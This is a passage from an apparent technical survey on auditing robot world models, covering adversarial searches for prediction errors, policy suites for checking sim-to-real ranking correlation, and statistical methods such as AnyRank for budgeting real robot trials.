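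A failure that persists at nearby inputs may matter more than one that occurs only at one exact position, because it is easier for a policy to encounter. To check for such failures, Shi and colleagues took inputs from a library of 3,510 and moved one coordinate at a time to the next grid value, a step of 96 to 120 pixels. The average error around the eight worst inputs was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. With a different set of seeds, the difference was smaller but in the same direction (0.997, 0.653 and 0.648).

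Some of the eight worst inputs may share a weakness, because their neighbourhoods can overlap. An isolated failure can be genuine, for example when a slight change of position decides whether the agent touches the block. Testing neighbouring inputs shows how far a failure extends, but shouldn't be a condition for reporting it.

The auditor also has to check that the fault lies in the predictions. The main model has no picture decoder, so Shi and colleagues used a separately trained decoder to read positions from its codes. In a simulated task with two rooms, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The decoder's error on codes of real observations rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so the decoder alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In another task, for 92 of 900 valid inputs, the agent passed through an opening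 in a wall but the model predicted that it would stay on the original side.

Simpler searches did as well as BasinLens, or better, in several other experiments:

- When only one factor varied, the Gaussian process found a top-scoring input in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens in 86.7%.
- On a grid of 431 combinations, random search succeeded in 82.8% of runs and the standard version of BasinLens in 80.3%. Two variants, one of which also modelled interactions between pairs of coordinates, reached about 96%.
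- In four studies that varied the opening of Atari games, random search or an uncertainty-based search did best, although these used only four or eight search seeds.
- In a maze task, a method similar to BasinLens was ahead of random search after 16 tests but slightly behind after eight. Here the uncertainty-based search was worse than random at both budgets.

Shi and colleagues conclude that changing one coordinate at a time helps most when the coordinates have different meanings and interact. This explanation is tentative because the model, the task and the error measure all changed between experiments. Random search takes little enough compute to include in any audit as a comparison.

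### When nobody can run a new policy

Sometimes a new policy is too dangerous or expensive to run, and the auditor has only recorded data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, use an adversary that changes the weights of the records instead of acting. The idea resembles the worst-case weighting of Voloshin and colleagues, but it applies to the one-step prediction loss $\ell_M$ and needs no value functions:

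$$\min_{M}\;\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a,x')\sim\text{data}}\left[\frac{\rho^{\beta}(x,a)}{\rho^{\mu}(x,a)}\;\ell_M(x,a,x')\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $\beta$ is the adversarial policy, and $\rho$ is how often each policy visits state $x$ and takes action $a$. Chen and colleagues use the formula to train a model $M$. To audit a finished model, an auditor needs only the maximisation over $\beta$.

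In their example, a policy tries to keep a ball at a height of 62.5. At height $y$, it pushes upwards by $a=(62.5-y)/15$, plus a little noise, and the ball's next height is $y+a$ on average. Since $y$ is close to $62.5-15a$ in the records, predicting the next height as $62.5-14a$ fits them nearly as well as $y+a$ does. But this prediction wrongly implies that a harder push lowers the ball. A model trained in the standard way made this mistake.

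At a height of 47.5, the usual push is 1.0, and both rules predict a next height of 48.5. If noise raises the push to 1.1, the correct rule predicts 48.6 and the wrong one predicts 47.1. Records with such unusual pushes are rare, so they have little effect on the ordinary average error. The adversary increases their weight until the mistake shows up in the weighted average.

An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on the worst point, so Chen and colleagues penalize concentrated weight. They then approximate the weights with networks that learn to tell the model's transitions from recorded ones. The weights are higher where the two are easy to tell apart, but also where real outcomes are very random. An auditor would need to correct for this randomness, because even a perfect model can't predict it. The theory also requires the behaviour policy to give every action a nonzero probability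 in every state.

The method, GALILEO, was tested on three simulated robots, with training data from one mediocre policy. A standard model fitted that data slightly better, but its error on recordings from other policies grew as training continued. GALILEO's error on those recordings was lower and more stable. GALILEO also ranked ten unseen policies more accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.29 for the next-best method.

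Managers at a real food-delivery company pay couriers larger allowances when couriers are scarce, so large allowances in the company's records go with fewer completed orders. The standard model predicted that paying more would reduce the supply of couriers. GALILEO predicted an increase, and data from a randomised trial supported its ordering of the predictions. In live tests in six cities, a policy planned with GALILEO improved supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points.

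But reweighting did not prevent model exploitation. When Chen and colleagues optimised policies inside the models for episodes of 1,000 steps, none of the models produced a reasonable policy for any of the robots. With episodes of 10 to 40 steps, GALILEO did well on two robots, but every model's policies made the third, a two-legged runner, stand still or move backwards. An optimiser can reach states that no recorded policy visited, so there is no data there to reweight. More recent adversaries such as PROWL avoid this limit by acting in the real environment, which requires new episodes.

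### Failures that matter and failures that anchoring hides

An adversary may find large errors that no user will ever encounter. Anchoring and validity rules reduce this risk, as the camera-swinging adversary shows, but neither guarantees that a failure matters. Shi and colleagues point out that a valid input can be extremely rare in use.

A large prediction error may not do much extra harm to planning either. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that ranked possible actions with the model against one that ranked them with the true simulator. They measured progress in units where 1 means moving the block all the way to the goal. From the starting positions with the largest prediction errors, the planner using the model made 0.443 units less progress than the one using the simulator. The gap was slightly larger, 0.471, from positions with middling errors, and 0.328 from random positions.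 Each group had only four positions, but the results give little reason to assume that the worst predictions cause the worst planning failures, so an auditor should also measure the loss on the task.

Anchoring can also hide failures that do matter. Suppose a model of the 20-step lock wrongly predicts that the lock will stay shut, the reference policy chooses each action half the time, and exposing the error adds 1 to the score. An adversary that always makes the correct choice has a divergence of 0.69 at every step. With $c=1.0$, opening the lock is worth 0.31 after the penalty. With $c=1.5$, it is worth −0.04, so the adversary does better by playing at random, and the error remains undiscovered.

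If a reference policy never takes some action, the penalty for taking it is infinite, so no adversary can test that action at any setting of $c$. Validity rules can similarly limit the search. The Push-T rule removes every start in which the agent is within 80 pixels of the block, although Nam and colleagues found some of the largest errors at contact. The agent can still reach the block later in the episode, but the search can't start it there.

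How strongly to anchor the search to the reference policy depends on the model's declared use. If the model only has to evaluate policies similar to the reference policy, a strong anchor keeps the search relevant. A planner isn't limited to such policies and may choose exactly the actions that the anchor discourages, so for a model meant for planning, the auditor should also run the planner without an anchor and measure its exploitability gap. Repeating the adversarial search with several values of $c$ would show which failures appear only as the anchor weakens.

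## Studies that test world models with suites of trained policies

A robotics team that has trained several policies has to decide which one to put on the robot, and physical testing is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trial runs took 100 hours of human work. A world model that ranks the policies correctly could replace most of those runs. To check a model's ranking, an auditor runs a suite of trained policies in the model and in reality, then compares the results.

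Trained policies, unlike most random or adversarial ones, are policies that somebody might deploy. But the suites are usually small, and the policies in them are often closely related.

### Paired runs

Each paired run tests a policy in closed loop from matching starting scenes in the world model and a reference environment, which is either a physical robot or a conventional simulator. A simulator can report success directly, but for the generated videos, a person or a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) has to judge whether the robot completed the task.

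The judge makes mistakes too. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on recordings with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of successful runs from a simulator and 81% of those from a real robot. Missed successes lower the measured success rates, but they can change the ranking of policies only if the judge misses a larger share for some policies than for others.

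Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat R_i$ its rate in the model. Most studies report the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a rising straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks instead of rates. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes each policy, finds the most serious misordering that involves it, and averages the results:

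$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

Swapping two policies that differ by 2 percentage points in reality therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than swapping two that differ by 50. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three measures to compare conventional simulators with real robots.

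A high Pearson correlation, like a good ranking, doesn't guarantee accurate values. A model that halves every success rate still scores 1.

### Where the policies come from

The least compute-intensive way to build a suite is to save one policy at several points during its training. *RoboScape* (2025) trained a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, on a simulated lifting task and saved it every 250 passes through the training data. Success rates over 100 runs in the world model and in the simulator had a correlation of 0.953.

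*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested a world model with eight checkpoints of one policy for a two-armed robot. The world model was a version of the Veo video generator fine-tuned on robot data. The checkpoints ran on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, including instructions with typing errors or in other languages. The model ranked the checkpoints accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

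The team also edited the starting images to change the background with a coloured cloth, add a soft toy or add an unfamiliar object to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes physically. For five checkpoints, predicted and real success rates agreed well when the background changed or a toy was present. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were harder to tell apart. The whole study took more than 1,600 real trials.

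*PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. Each version ran from 300 starting states in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, and the world model ranked all eight versions correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

Training policies on different data gives a suite more kinds of failure. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) built 18 policies from human demonstrations that varied in amount and quality. Some were diffusion policies trained from scratch, and others were fine-tuned versions of π0, a large pretrained robot policy. Each policy ran 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in each world model. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.877 for a world model trained on autonomous play. During this play, one network proposed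 tasks and a robot policy attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision.

Models trained on human demonstrations or human play did worse. On test clips, their most common error was to show a success that never happened. Human play gave the worst results, even though the operators had handled the objects freely. Yin and colleagues suggest that the variety in human play didn't match what trained policies do. Hansen and Wang similarly found that varied test data can be misleading about planning.

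Other suites combine policies from different developers. *WorldEval* (2025) compared four, including DexVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, and found that those that performed well in reality also performed well in the model. *dWorldEval* (2026), built on a discrete diffusion model, also estimates policy performance and compares rankings, according to *WorldFailBench*. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies, running each five times in reality and 11 times in the model per task. One unlucky run in five can lower a policy's average by as much as 20 percentage points, so an audit of this size can confirm only large differences. By contrast, *WoVR+* (2026), which presents a world model for training robot policies, ran each of two policies 120 times per task on a real robot and 120 times in the model.

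| Study | Policies | Runs of each policy (reference, model) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | Checkpoints of one diffusion policy | 100, 100 | 0.95 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 versions of one policy | 300, 300 | 0.99 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 from two families | 20, 50 | 0.88 |
| *WoVR+* | 2 policies on 3 tasks | 120, 120 per task | 0.97 |
| *WorldFailBench* | 5 policies on each of 20 tasks | 50, 50 per task | 0.60 (best of seven models) |

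The last correlation is far lower than the others. Part of the reason may be how each study calculated it.

### A high correlation and a wrong choice

Suppose a team has five policies with these success rates:

| Policy | Reality | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% |
| B | 40% | 42% |
| C | 80% | 84% |
| D | 83% | 80% |
| E | 86% | 76% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the MMRV is only 0.03. But the model reverses the order of the three best policies, which are the only ones the team would consider. Without A and B, the correlation is −1. A team that trusted the model would deploy C and lose 6 percentage points compared with E.

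Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.6 and pairwise ranking accuracy is 0.7, so these measures give some warning, but they are just as easy to inflate. If the team adds 20 more weak policies that the model ranks correctly, $\rho$ rises to 0.997 and pairwise accuracy to 0.99, even though the top three remain in reverse order.

The general effect is simple to calculate. If real success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ across the suite and the model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $e$, then in a large suite

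$$r\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

If a model's predictions have errors of 5 percentage points, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0.98 when the policies' actual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.45 when the standard deviation is 2.5 points, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. A suite that runs from half-trained to finished checkpoints tends to produce a high correlation because its scores vary widely.

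The comparison model in *PrimeSim*, a fine-tuned public video generator, had a correlation of 0.91 over the same eight policies, but it underestimated the three strongest by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points.

| Real success | Success in the comparison model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy came last of the three, but only by one run in 300 behind the 79% policy. An auditor should therefore also report the correlation, or just the errors, for the policies being considered for deployment. Telling these policies apart takes many more trials than separating good policies from bad ones.

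Combining several tasks can inflate a correlation in the same way. *WoVR+* tested two policies on three tasks and calculated the correlation across the six task-policy pairs. Suppose one policy succeeds on 20%, 50% and 80% of runs on the three tasks, and the other does 5 percentage points better on each. A world model that swaps the two policies' success rates on every task would still have a correlation of 0.98, because it gets the difficulty of the tasks right. Nothing suggests that the model in *WoVR+* makes this mistake, but its reported correlation of 0.97 doesn't rule it out.

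*WorldFailBench* avoids the problem by calculating the correlation across policies within each task, then averaging over tasks. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the best of seven world models scored 0.597 and the others scored between −0.31 and 0.26. Rerunning the policies in the simulator gave 0.942, so chance variation between runs explains only a small part of the shortfall. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so the method of calculation can't explain the whole difference from the earlier results.

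### Policies with added noise

Quevedo and colleagues tested their world model with policies that behave less like its training data, which included recordings of OpenVLA's own runs in LIBERO. They added random noise to OpenVLA's actions at three levels and compared its success rates in the world model with those in the simulator. The rates in the first row below are equally weighted averages over four groups of tasks.

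| Policy | Simulator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no added noise | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the model overestimated every noisy policy but kept their order. The evidence for the order is weak, because the simulator's values of 0.09 and 0.06 have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06. A random ranking of three policies would also be right one time in six.

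The first row shows a more serious problem. The model scores the original policy slightly below its least noisy copy, although the original succeeds about seven times as often in the simulator. The difference between the two model scores is within the margin of error, so the scores do not distinguish a working policy from one that almost always failed. The model underestimated familiar behaviour and overestimated unfamiliar behaviour, which hid the real difference.

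A later version of this work, *WorldGym*, uses a suite of three robot policies on 17 real-robot tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated that test in five world models. These models refine each prediction over several steps and run faster with fewer steps. With two steps, the models trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, reversing their order on the real robot. Models trained to make their internal codes predictable over time kept the right order. An audit result therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and a team that later speeds up the model needs to repeat the test.

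### Actions that no expert would take

Success rates don't show whether an error began with the robot's motion, the object's response or the judge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, examine the robot's motion separately with a benchmark called WorldEcho. It contains 1,750 action sequences on 50 RoboTwin tasks, in five categories:

- the expert's own actions from the same starting scene
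- expert actions replayed from a different starting scene, where they may fail
- expert actions with small changes
- actions chosen by a trained policy
- actions sampled from everything the robot can feasibly do

The simulator executes every sequence, including the unsuccessful ones, so each prediction can be checked against the simulated result. A separate network then estimates the position and rotation of the robot's grippers from the generated and reference videos, and the score measures how much the two paths differ. Videos in which the arm blurs or disappears receive a fixed penalty instead.

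Six world models trained on expert demonstrations all did worse on the other four categories. Their combined error, which also includes rotation, rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. An audit that only replayed expert actions would have missed these increases.

The ranking of the models depends on the penalty. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the smallest path error of the six, but 13% of its videos failed the visual check, which put it third on the combined score. An auditor who adds up different kinds of error should also report each kind separately.

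Training on a wider range of actions reduced the combined error for all six models. But the wider data included the same categories as the test, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle a new kind of behaviour. WorldEcho also doesn't test whether a model ranks policies correctly. A model could follow the arm accurately and still be wrong about whether the cup tips over.

### Failures behind the success rate

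Success rates can match even when the model is wrong about individual starting scenes, because opposite errors cancel. The policies might also fail for different reasons in the model and in reality, which would mislead an engineer who used the model to find what needs fixing.

*WorldFailBench* compares the stages of a task at which different policies fail. Two experts labelled the stage for each unsuccessful run. The model with the highest success-rate correlation, 0.597, had a failure-stage correlation of only 0.052. Rerunning the simulator gave a failure-stage correlation of 0.903.

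In one task, a policy sorts blocks by size. In the simulator, 66% of its runs failed when it tried to grasp the small block and 16% when it put a block down. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. Engineers who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing, even though the policy's main problem was grasping.

The benchmark also includes a search for small changes in a scene that sharply reduce a policy's success. One policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0% when the starting angle of a bottle changed by 20 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. The pairs were chosen for their large differences in success in the simulator, so a model that predicted the same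 sharp drop, but a few degrees later, would also count as understating it. Even so, a policy that looks robust in one of these models may not be robust.

Ma and colleagues judge individual runs in their benchmark, WMBench. It has eight real-robot tasks and 2,989 recorded trajectories, about half from human operators and half from trained policies. They collected 324,000 short generated clips from more than 100 teams in a public competition and joined the clips into complete episodes. People then scored each episode from 0 to 3, with two points for the right outcome and one for visual quality.

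Ma and colleagues used these scores to test which automatic video measures identify good evaluators. Across the submitted models, consistency of the main objects correlated with the human score at 0.88, while consistency of the background correlated at −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, whatever the policy does. Measures of visual fidelity as a group correlated at 0.78, which seems to contradict earlier evidence that visual quality is a poor guide to usefulness. Part of this correlation comes from the human scoring scale, which gives one of its three points for visual quality.

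### A fixed policy that sees only predictions

Reka's *WorldModelGym* uses a different kind of paired run. The policy receives the world model's predicted images, but the real environment carries out its actions and awards the reward. If $R_1$ is the policy's average return when it sees real images and $R_2$ its return when it sees predictions, the model's score is

$$\text{retention}=\frac{R_2}{R_1}.$$

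A policy that earns 200 points with real images and 150 with predicted ones has a retention of 0.75. At fixed intervals, the model receives the real observations and corrects its internal state, because even a perfect model can't predict which outcome will occur in a random environment.

The benchmark covers 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks, with one trained policy for each. Developers who submit a model can't choose the policy or train one to suit the model. Reka argues that an agent trained inside a model may learn to avoid the regions where the model is wrong, so its high return is little evidence of the model's accuracy elsewhere.

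The benchmark uses only one policy per task, so it can't show whether a model ranks policies correctly. A random policy has the same expected return whatever observations it receives, so the benchmark uses competent policies. But a competent policy that has memorised a fixed sequence of actions, as some agents do in deterministic Atari games, would also have a retention of 1 with any model, even one that predicted blank screens.

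Retention also does not depend on the model's own reward predictions. In the fork example, a model that draws the road correctly but predicts a reward for both turns would score 1, because the policy would still turn the way it always does. Planning with that model could fail badly. The evaluator records the gap between predicted and real rewards separately, and an auditor should check it for any model meant for planning.

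### One family or several

Checkpoints of one policy share an architecture and much of their training data, so they may also share habits, such as the angle from which they approach an object. A world model that has learned the results of those habits can rank every checkpoint correctly and still be inaccurate for a policy with different habits.

| Variation | Studies |
|---|---|
| One policy family | *RoboScape*, the Gemini Robotics Team, *PrimeSim*, the noise test by Quevedo and colleagues, the policy recordings in WMBench |
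| Several policy families | Yin and colleagues, *WorldEval*, *Persistent Robot World Models*, the RoboTwin tests in *WorldFailBench* |

Testing a world model on several families of policies is different from holding one out, which means keeping all of that family's runs out of the training data and then testing the model on that family. WMBench splits its training and test data by episode, so episodes from the same family can appear in both. This split tests whether a model can handle new starting scenes, but not a new policy.

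*PlayWorld* comes closest to a held-out test of ranking. Its play data came from a single robot policy, and none came from the diffusion policies in the suite, which Yin and colleagues trained from scratch. But the correlation of 0.877 combines both policy families, so it doesn't show how well the model ranked the diffusion policies alone or whether its scores were biased toward one family. The RoboTwin training data for WorldEcho's expert-trained models included no actions from trained policies, so that category of actions provides a held-out test of how well the models follow actions.

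In the noise test, the model ranked the noisy policies in the right order but couldn't separate them from the original. Reporting the average signed error for each family would reveal this kind of bias even when the ranking within every family is perfect.

### Suites without an optimised policy

Yu and colleagues recommend four sets of policies. These suites mostly supply the anchor policies, with a few shifted ones such as the noisy copies of OpenVLA, and rarely include a policy optimised inside the world model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a controller that exploits the simulator's errors.

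Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned a diffusion policy by reinforcement learning inside two world models, one trained on robot play and one on human demonstrations. Fine-tuning in the play-trained model raised real success rates by up to 65%. In the demonstration-trained model, the policy learned to exploit failures that the model didn't detect, and its real success rate fell. The play-trained model, which had also ranked the 18 policies better, was therefore better for training, but this comparison covered only two models and two tasks.

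The optimiser was also fairly restricted. It left the original policy unchanged and chose only the random noise from which that policy generated its actions, so the new behaviour stayed close to what the original could already do. The KL anchor in *PROWL* has a similar effect. An optimiser that could change the whole policy might have found errors in the play-trained model too.

In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues tried to improve policies for four real-robot tasks using either their own world model, trained on a wide range of actions, or an existing one trained on expert demonstrations. Final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with their own model. With the existing model, the success rate on the task of putting pens in a holder fell from 72% to 64%. With 25 trials per policy, that is a difference of two successes, which could easily be due to chance.

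An auditor can add an optimised policy to an existing suite. Suppose the team with policies A to E trains a sixth inside the model, and it succeeds in 95% of runs there but only 30% in reality. The model now ranks this policy first, although it is second-worst in reality, and the correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.62. In a larger suite, one such policy would lower the correlation much less, so the auditor should report its exploitability gap of 65 percentage points separately.

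## How to spend a limited test budget

Running five policies 100 times each on a robot takes more than eight hours at a minute per run, and the results may still not show which of the two best policies is better. An auditor therefore has to decide how many policies to test, how many runs to give each one, and when to stop.

### Four kinds of cost

An auditor pays for training the test policies, running them in the real system or a trusted simulator, running the world model, and checking apparent failures. For $m$ policies, the total cost is

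$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(T_i+n_iR+k_iM\big)+FK,$$

where $T_i$ is the cost of training policy $i$, and $n_i$ and $k_i$ are its numbers of real runs and model runs, which cost $R$ and $M$ each. $F$ is the number of apparent failures and $K$ the cost of checking one.

Runs on a physical robot use much of the test budget. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) needed about a minute per run, including resetting the scene, so their 2,331 runs took about 39 hours. Ma and colleagues cite a case in which each run took 2.4 minutes. Checking the selected inputs also uses budget. Shi and colleagues retested each one with 16 new random seeds, twice as many as in the search.

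An auditor who compares several world models can reuse the real runs of fixed policies. Testing ten models on five fixed policies, with 100 real runs per policy, takes 500 real runs in total. But a policy optimised inside one model is specific to that model, so adding one such policy for each of the ten models, with 100 runs each, takes another 1,000 real runs.

The most efficient test policy can change with the time each test takes to run. In the main chess example of Balogh and Jelasity, random play forced an illegal move in 9.3% of games and took 0.9 seconds per game. The illegal-reply rule forced one in 44.5% of games but took 28.7 seconds per game. Random play found nearly seven times as many failures per second of computing. If each game took another minute to run, as a robot trial does, the illegal-reply rule would find more than three times as many failures as random play in the same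 time.

### How many runs each policy needs

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, its measured success rate over $n$ independent runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true success rate of 0.5, this is 0.11 for 20 runs and 0.05 for 100.

Comparing two policies takes more runs because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each policy then needs about

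$$n\approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. The table gives the result for success rates on either side of 0.5, at one minute per run.

| True difference | Runs of each policy | Hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 390 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 52 |

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 30 real runs per policy as the normal range in robotics research. With 25 runs per policy, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 is only about 11%.

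Too few runs can also make a good world model look bad. Suppose a model predicts every policy's value perfectly, and each policy succeeds half the time. With 20 real runs per policy, chance alone produces a mean value error of about 0.09. With 100 runs, the error is still about 0.04. An auditor should compare any reported error with the error expected from chance for the number of runs used.

If a policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a policy that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. In general, the 95% upper limit after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

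If an auditor runs one policy 300 times and sees no failures, the policy's failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to that policy, under the same range of starting conditions. If the auditor instead runs ten policies 30 times each and again sees no failures, their average failure rate is still below about 1%, but the limit for any one of them is 9.5%.

### More policies or more runs

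Suppose a model has an error that only 5% of candidate policies ever encounter, and those policies encounter it in 10% of their runs. An auditor has 300 runs to divide among randomly chosen policies. The last column gives the standard error of each policy's success rate if the true rate is 0.5.

| Policies | Runs of each | Chance of encountering the error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 14% | 0.05 |
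| 30 | 10 | 63% | 0.16 |
| 300 | 1 | 78% | 0.50 |

Spreading the runs over more policies makes the error much easier to find, but the auditor learns less about each policy. Going from 30 policies to 300 adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of finding the error, and it may exceed the budget if someone has to train the policies first.

For estimating a model's average value error over a large family of policies, the best compromise has a simple formula. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the model's true error from one policy to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the result of a single run. With $m$ policies and $n$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

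$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big).$$

If adding a policy costs $T$ and each run costs $R$, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$n=\frac{\sigma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{T}{R}}.$$

At a success rate of 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $s=0.1$, one-minute runs and a ten-hour budget, the best plan is to run about 43 policies 10 times each if loading an existing policy takes four minutes. If preparing each new policy takes an hour, the best plan is to run six policies 39 times each.

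The formula assumes that the auditor draws policies at random from the family and cares about the average. An auditor who has to rank the three best policies should give most of the runs to those three.

### Choosing a subset from a pool

An auditor often has more candidate policies than the budget allows them to test, such as hundreds from a MAP-Elites archive. If a few trial runs in a simulator show which cells of a grid each policy reaches, the auditor can choose policies greedily. At each step, they add the policy that reaches the most new cells per unit of budget used, among those that fit the remaining budget.

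Suppose the budget is 3 units. One policy uses all 3 and covers six cells. Three others use 1 unit each and add three, two and two new cells. The 3-unit policy covers the most cells on its own but only two per unit, while the first 1-unit policy covers three. The greedy rule therefore picks the three 1-unit policies and covers seven cells in total.

When all policies cost the same, the greedy rule always covers at least 63% as many cells as the best possible choice. To see why, suppose the budget allows $k$ policies and the best $k$ cover $B$ cells. If the greedy choices so far cover $G$ cells, the best $k$ policies together must reach at least $B-G$ new ones, so at least one of them reaches $(B-G)/k$. The greedy rule picks a policy at least as good as that one, so each step reduces the shortfall by at least a fraction $1/k$. After $k$ steps, the shortfall is at most

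$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k B\;\le\;\frac{B}{e}\;\approx\;0.37\,B.$$

This guarantee fails when policies have unequal costs. Suppose the budget is again 3, one policy costs 1 and covers three cells, and another costs 3 and covers eight. The greedy rule selects the first policy because it covers more cells per unit of cost. That leaves a budget of 2, which is too little for the second policy, so the audit covers three cells instead of eight. An auditor can guard against this by also finding the single policy within the budget that covers the most cells, and using whichever selection covers more.

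The same method works when policies reach cells only some of the time. The auditor then chooses individual runs, and the score is the expected number of cells that at least one run reaches. If a policy reaches a cell in half of its runs, the first run adds 0.5 to the score, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so the auditor soon switches to other policies. The 63% guarantee still holds if every run uses the same amount of the budget.

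However, greedy selection maximises coverage, which isn't the same as finding errors. If the grid omits a variable that matters, such as whether a gripper is open, varying it doesn't increase a policy's coverage score.

### Choosing the next run from the results so far

Fixed sample sizes waste runs when the answer is clear early. But repeating an ordinary significance test as runs come in raises the chance of a false finding. If two policies are equally good and the auditor tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, that chance is about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) makes the same point about adding runs after an inconclusive test.

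That paper introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies by their success rates. The evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the error rate within the chosen limit. If the planned runs end without enough evidence, the result is inconclusive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial scores, such as credit for grasping an object but dropping it. On average, its tests reached a decision well before the planned 1,000 runs.

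Ranking several policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five policies to 105 for 15. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among the pairs. With five policies and an overall rate of 5%, each pair is tested at 0.5%, which raises the number of runs needed per policy from 390 to about 660.

AnyRank reduces the number of runs needed in two ways. Once it has ranked the two policies in a pair, it passes that pair's share of the permitted error rate to the remaining pairs. With ten pairs, an overall limit of 10% and equal sharing, the last undecided pair gets the full 10% instead of 1%. In an ordinary one-sided test, this would cut the runs that pair needs by 55%. AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next, favouring policies that have had fewer runs than the other policy in pairs with a large share of the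 limit. If it has found that A is worse than B and B is worse than C, it needs no further runs to compare A with C.

Using records of more than 7,000 robot runs, Badithela and colleagues found that AnyRank needed about half as many runs as the Bonferroni method to rank four policies completely. In a test on synthetic data with ten policies and up to 5,000 runs of each, AnyRank used 3,259 runs in total and Bonferroni used 5,191. With 20 policies and at most 500 runs of each, the totals were closer, at 9,075 and 9,220, but AnyRank settled 182 of the 190 pairs and Bonferroni settled 175.

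Some policies perform too similarly for any method to rank reliably. After 5,106 runs of seven policies, AnyRank could not separate the best five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. Bradley–Terry models, which leaderboards often use to turn pairwise preferences into a full ranking, put all seven in order, but the order of several policies changed between 2,450 and 5,106 runs.

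AnyRank can also use a world model's predictions to decide how to divide the error limit at the start. In one test, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real results of the best six policies. The guarantee still held, and AnyRank needed about as many runs as it did without predictions. On a towel-folding task, a better world model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89, but using them reduced real runs only from 204 to 195. Most of AnyRank's savings therefore come from its statistics rather than the world model.

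Tasks differ in cost as well. Switching to another policy may need only a change of software, while switching to another task means that someone has to rearrange the scene. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, train a small network to predict the results of every policy on every task. They then choose the next pair of policy and task by the score

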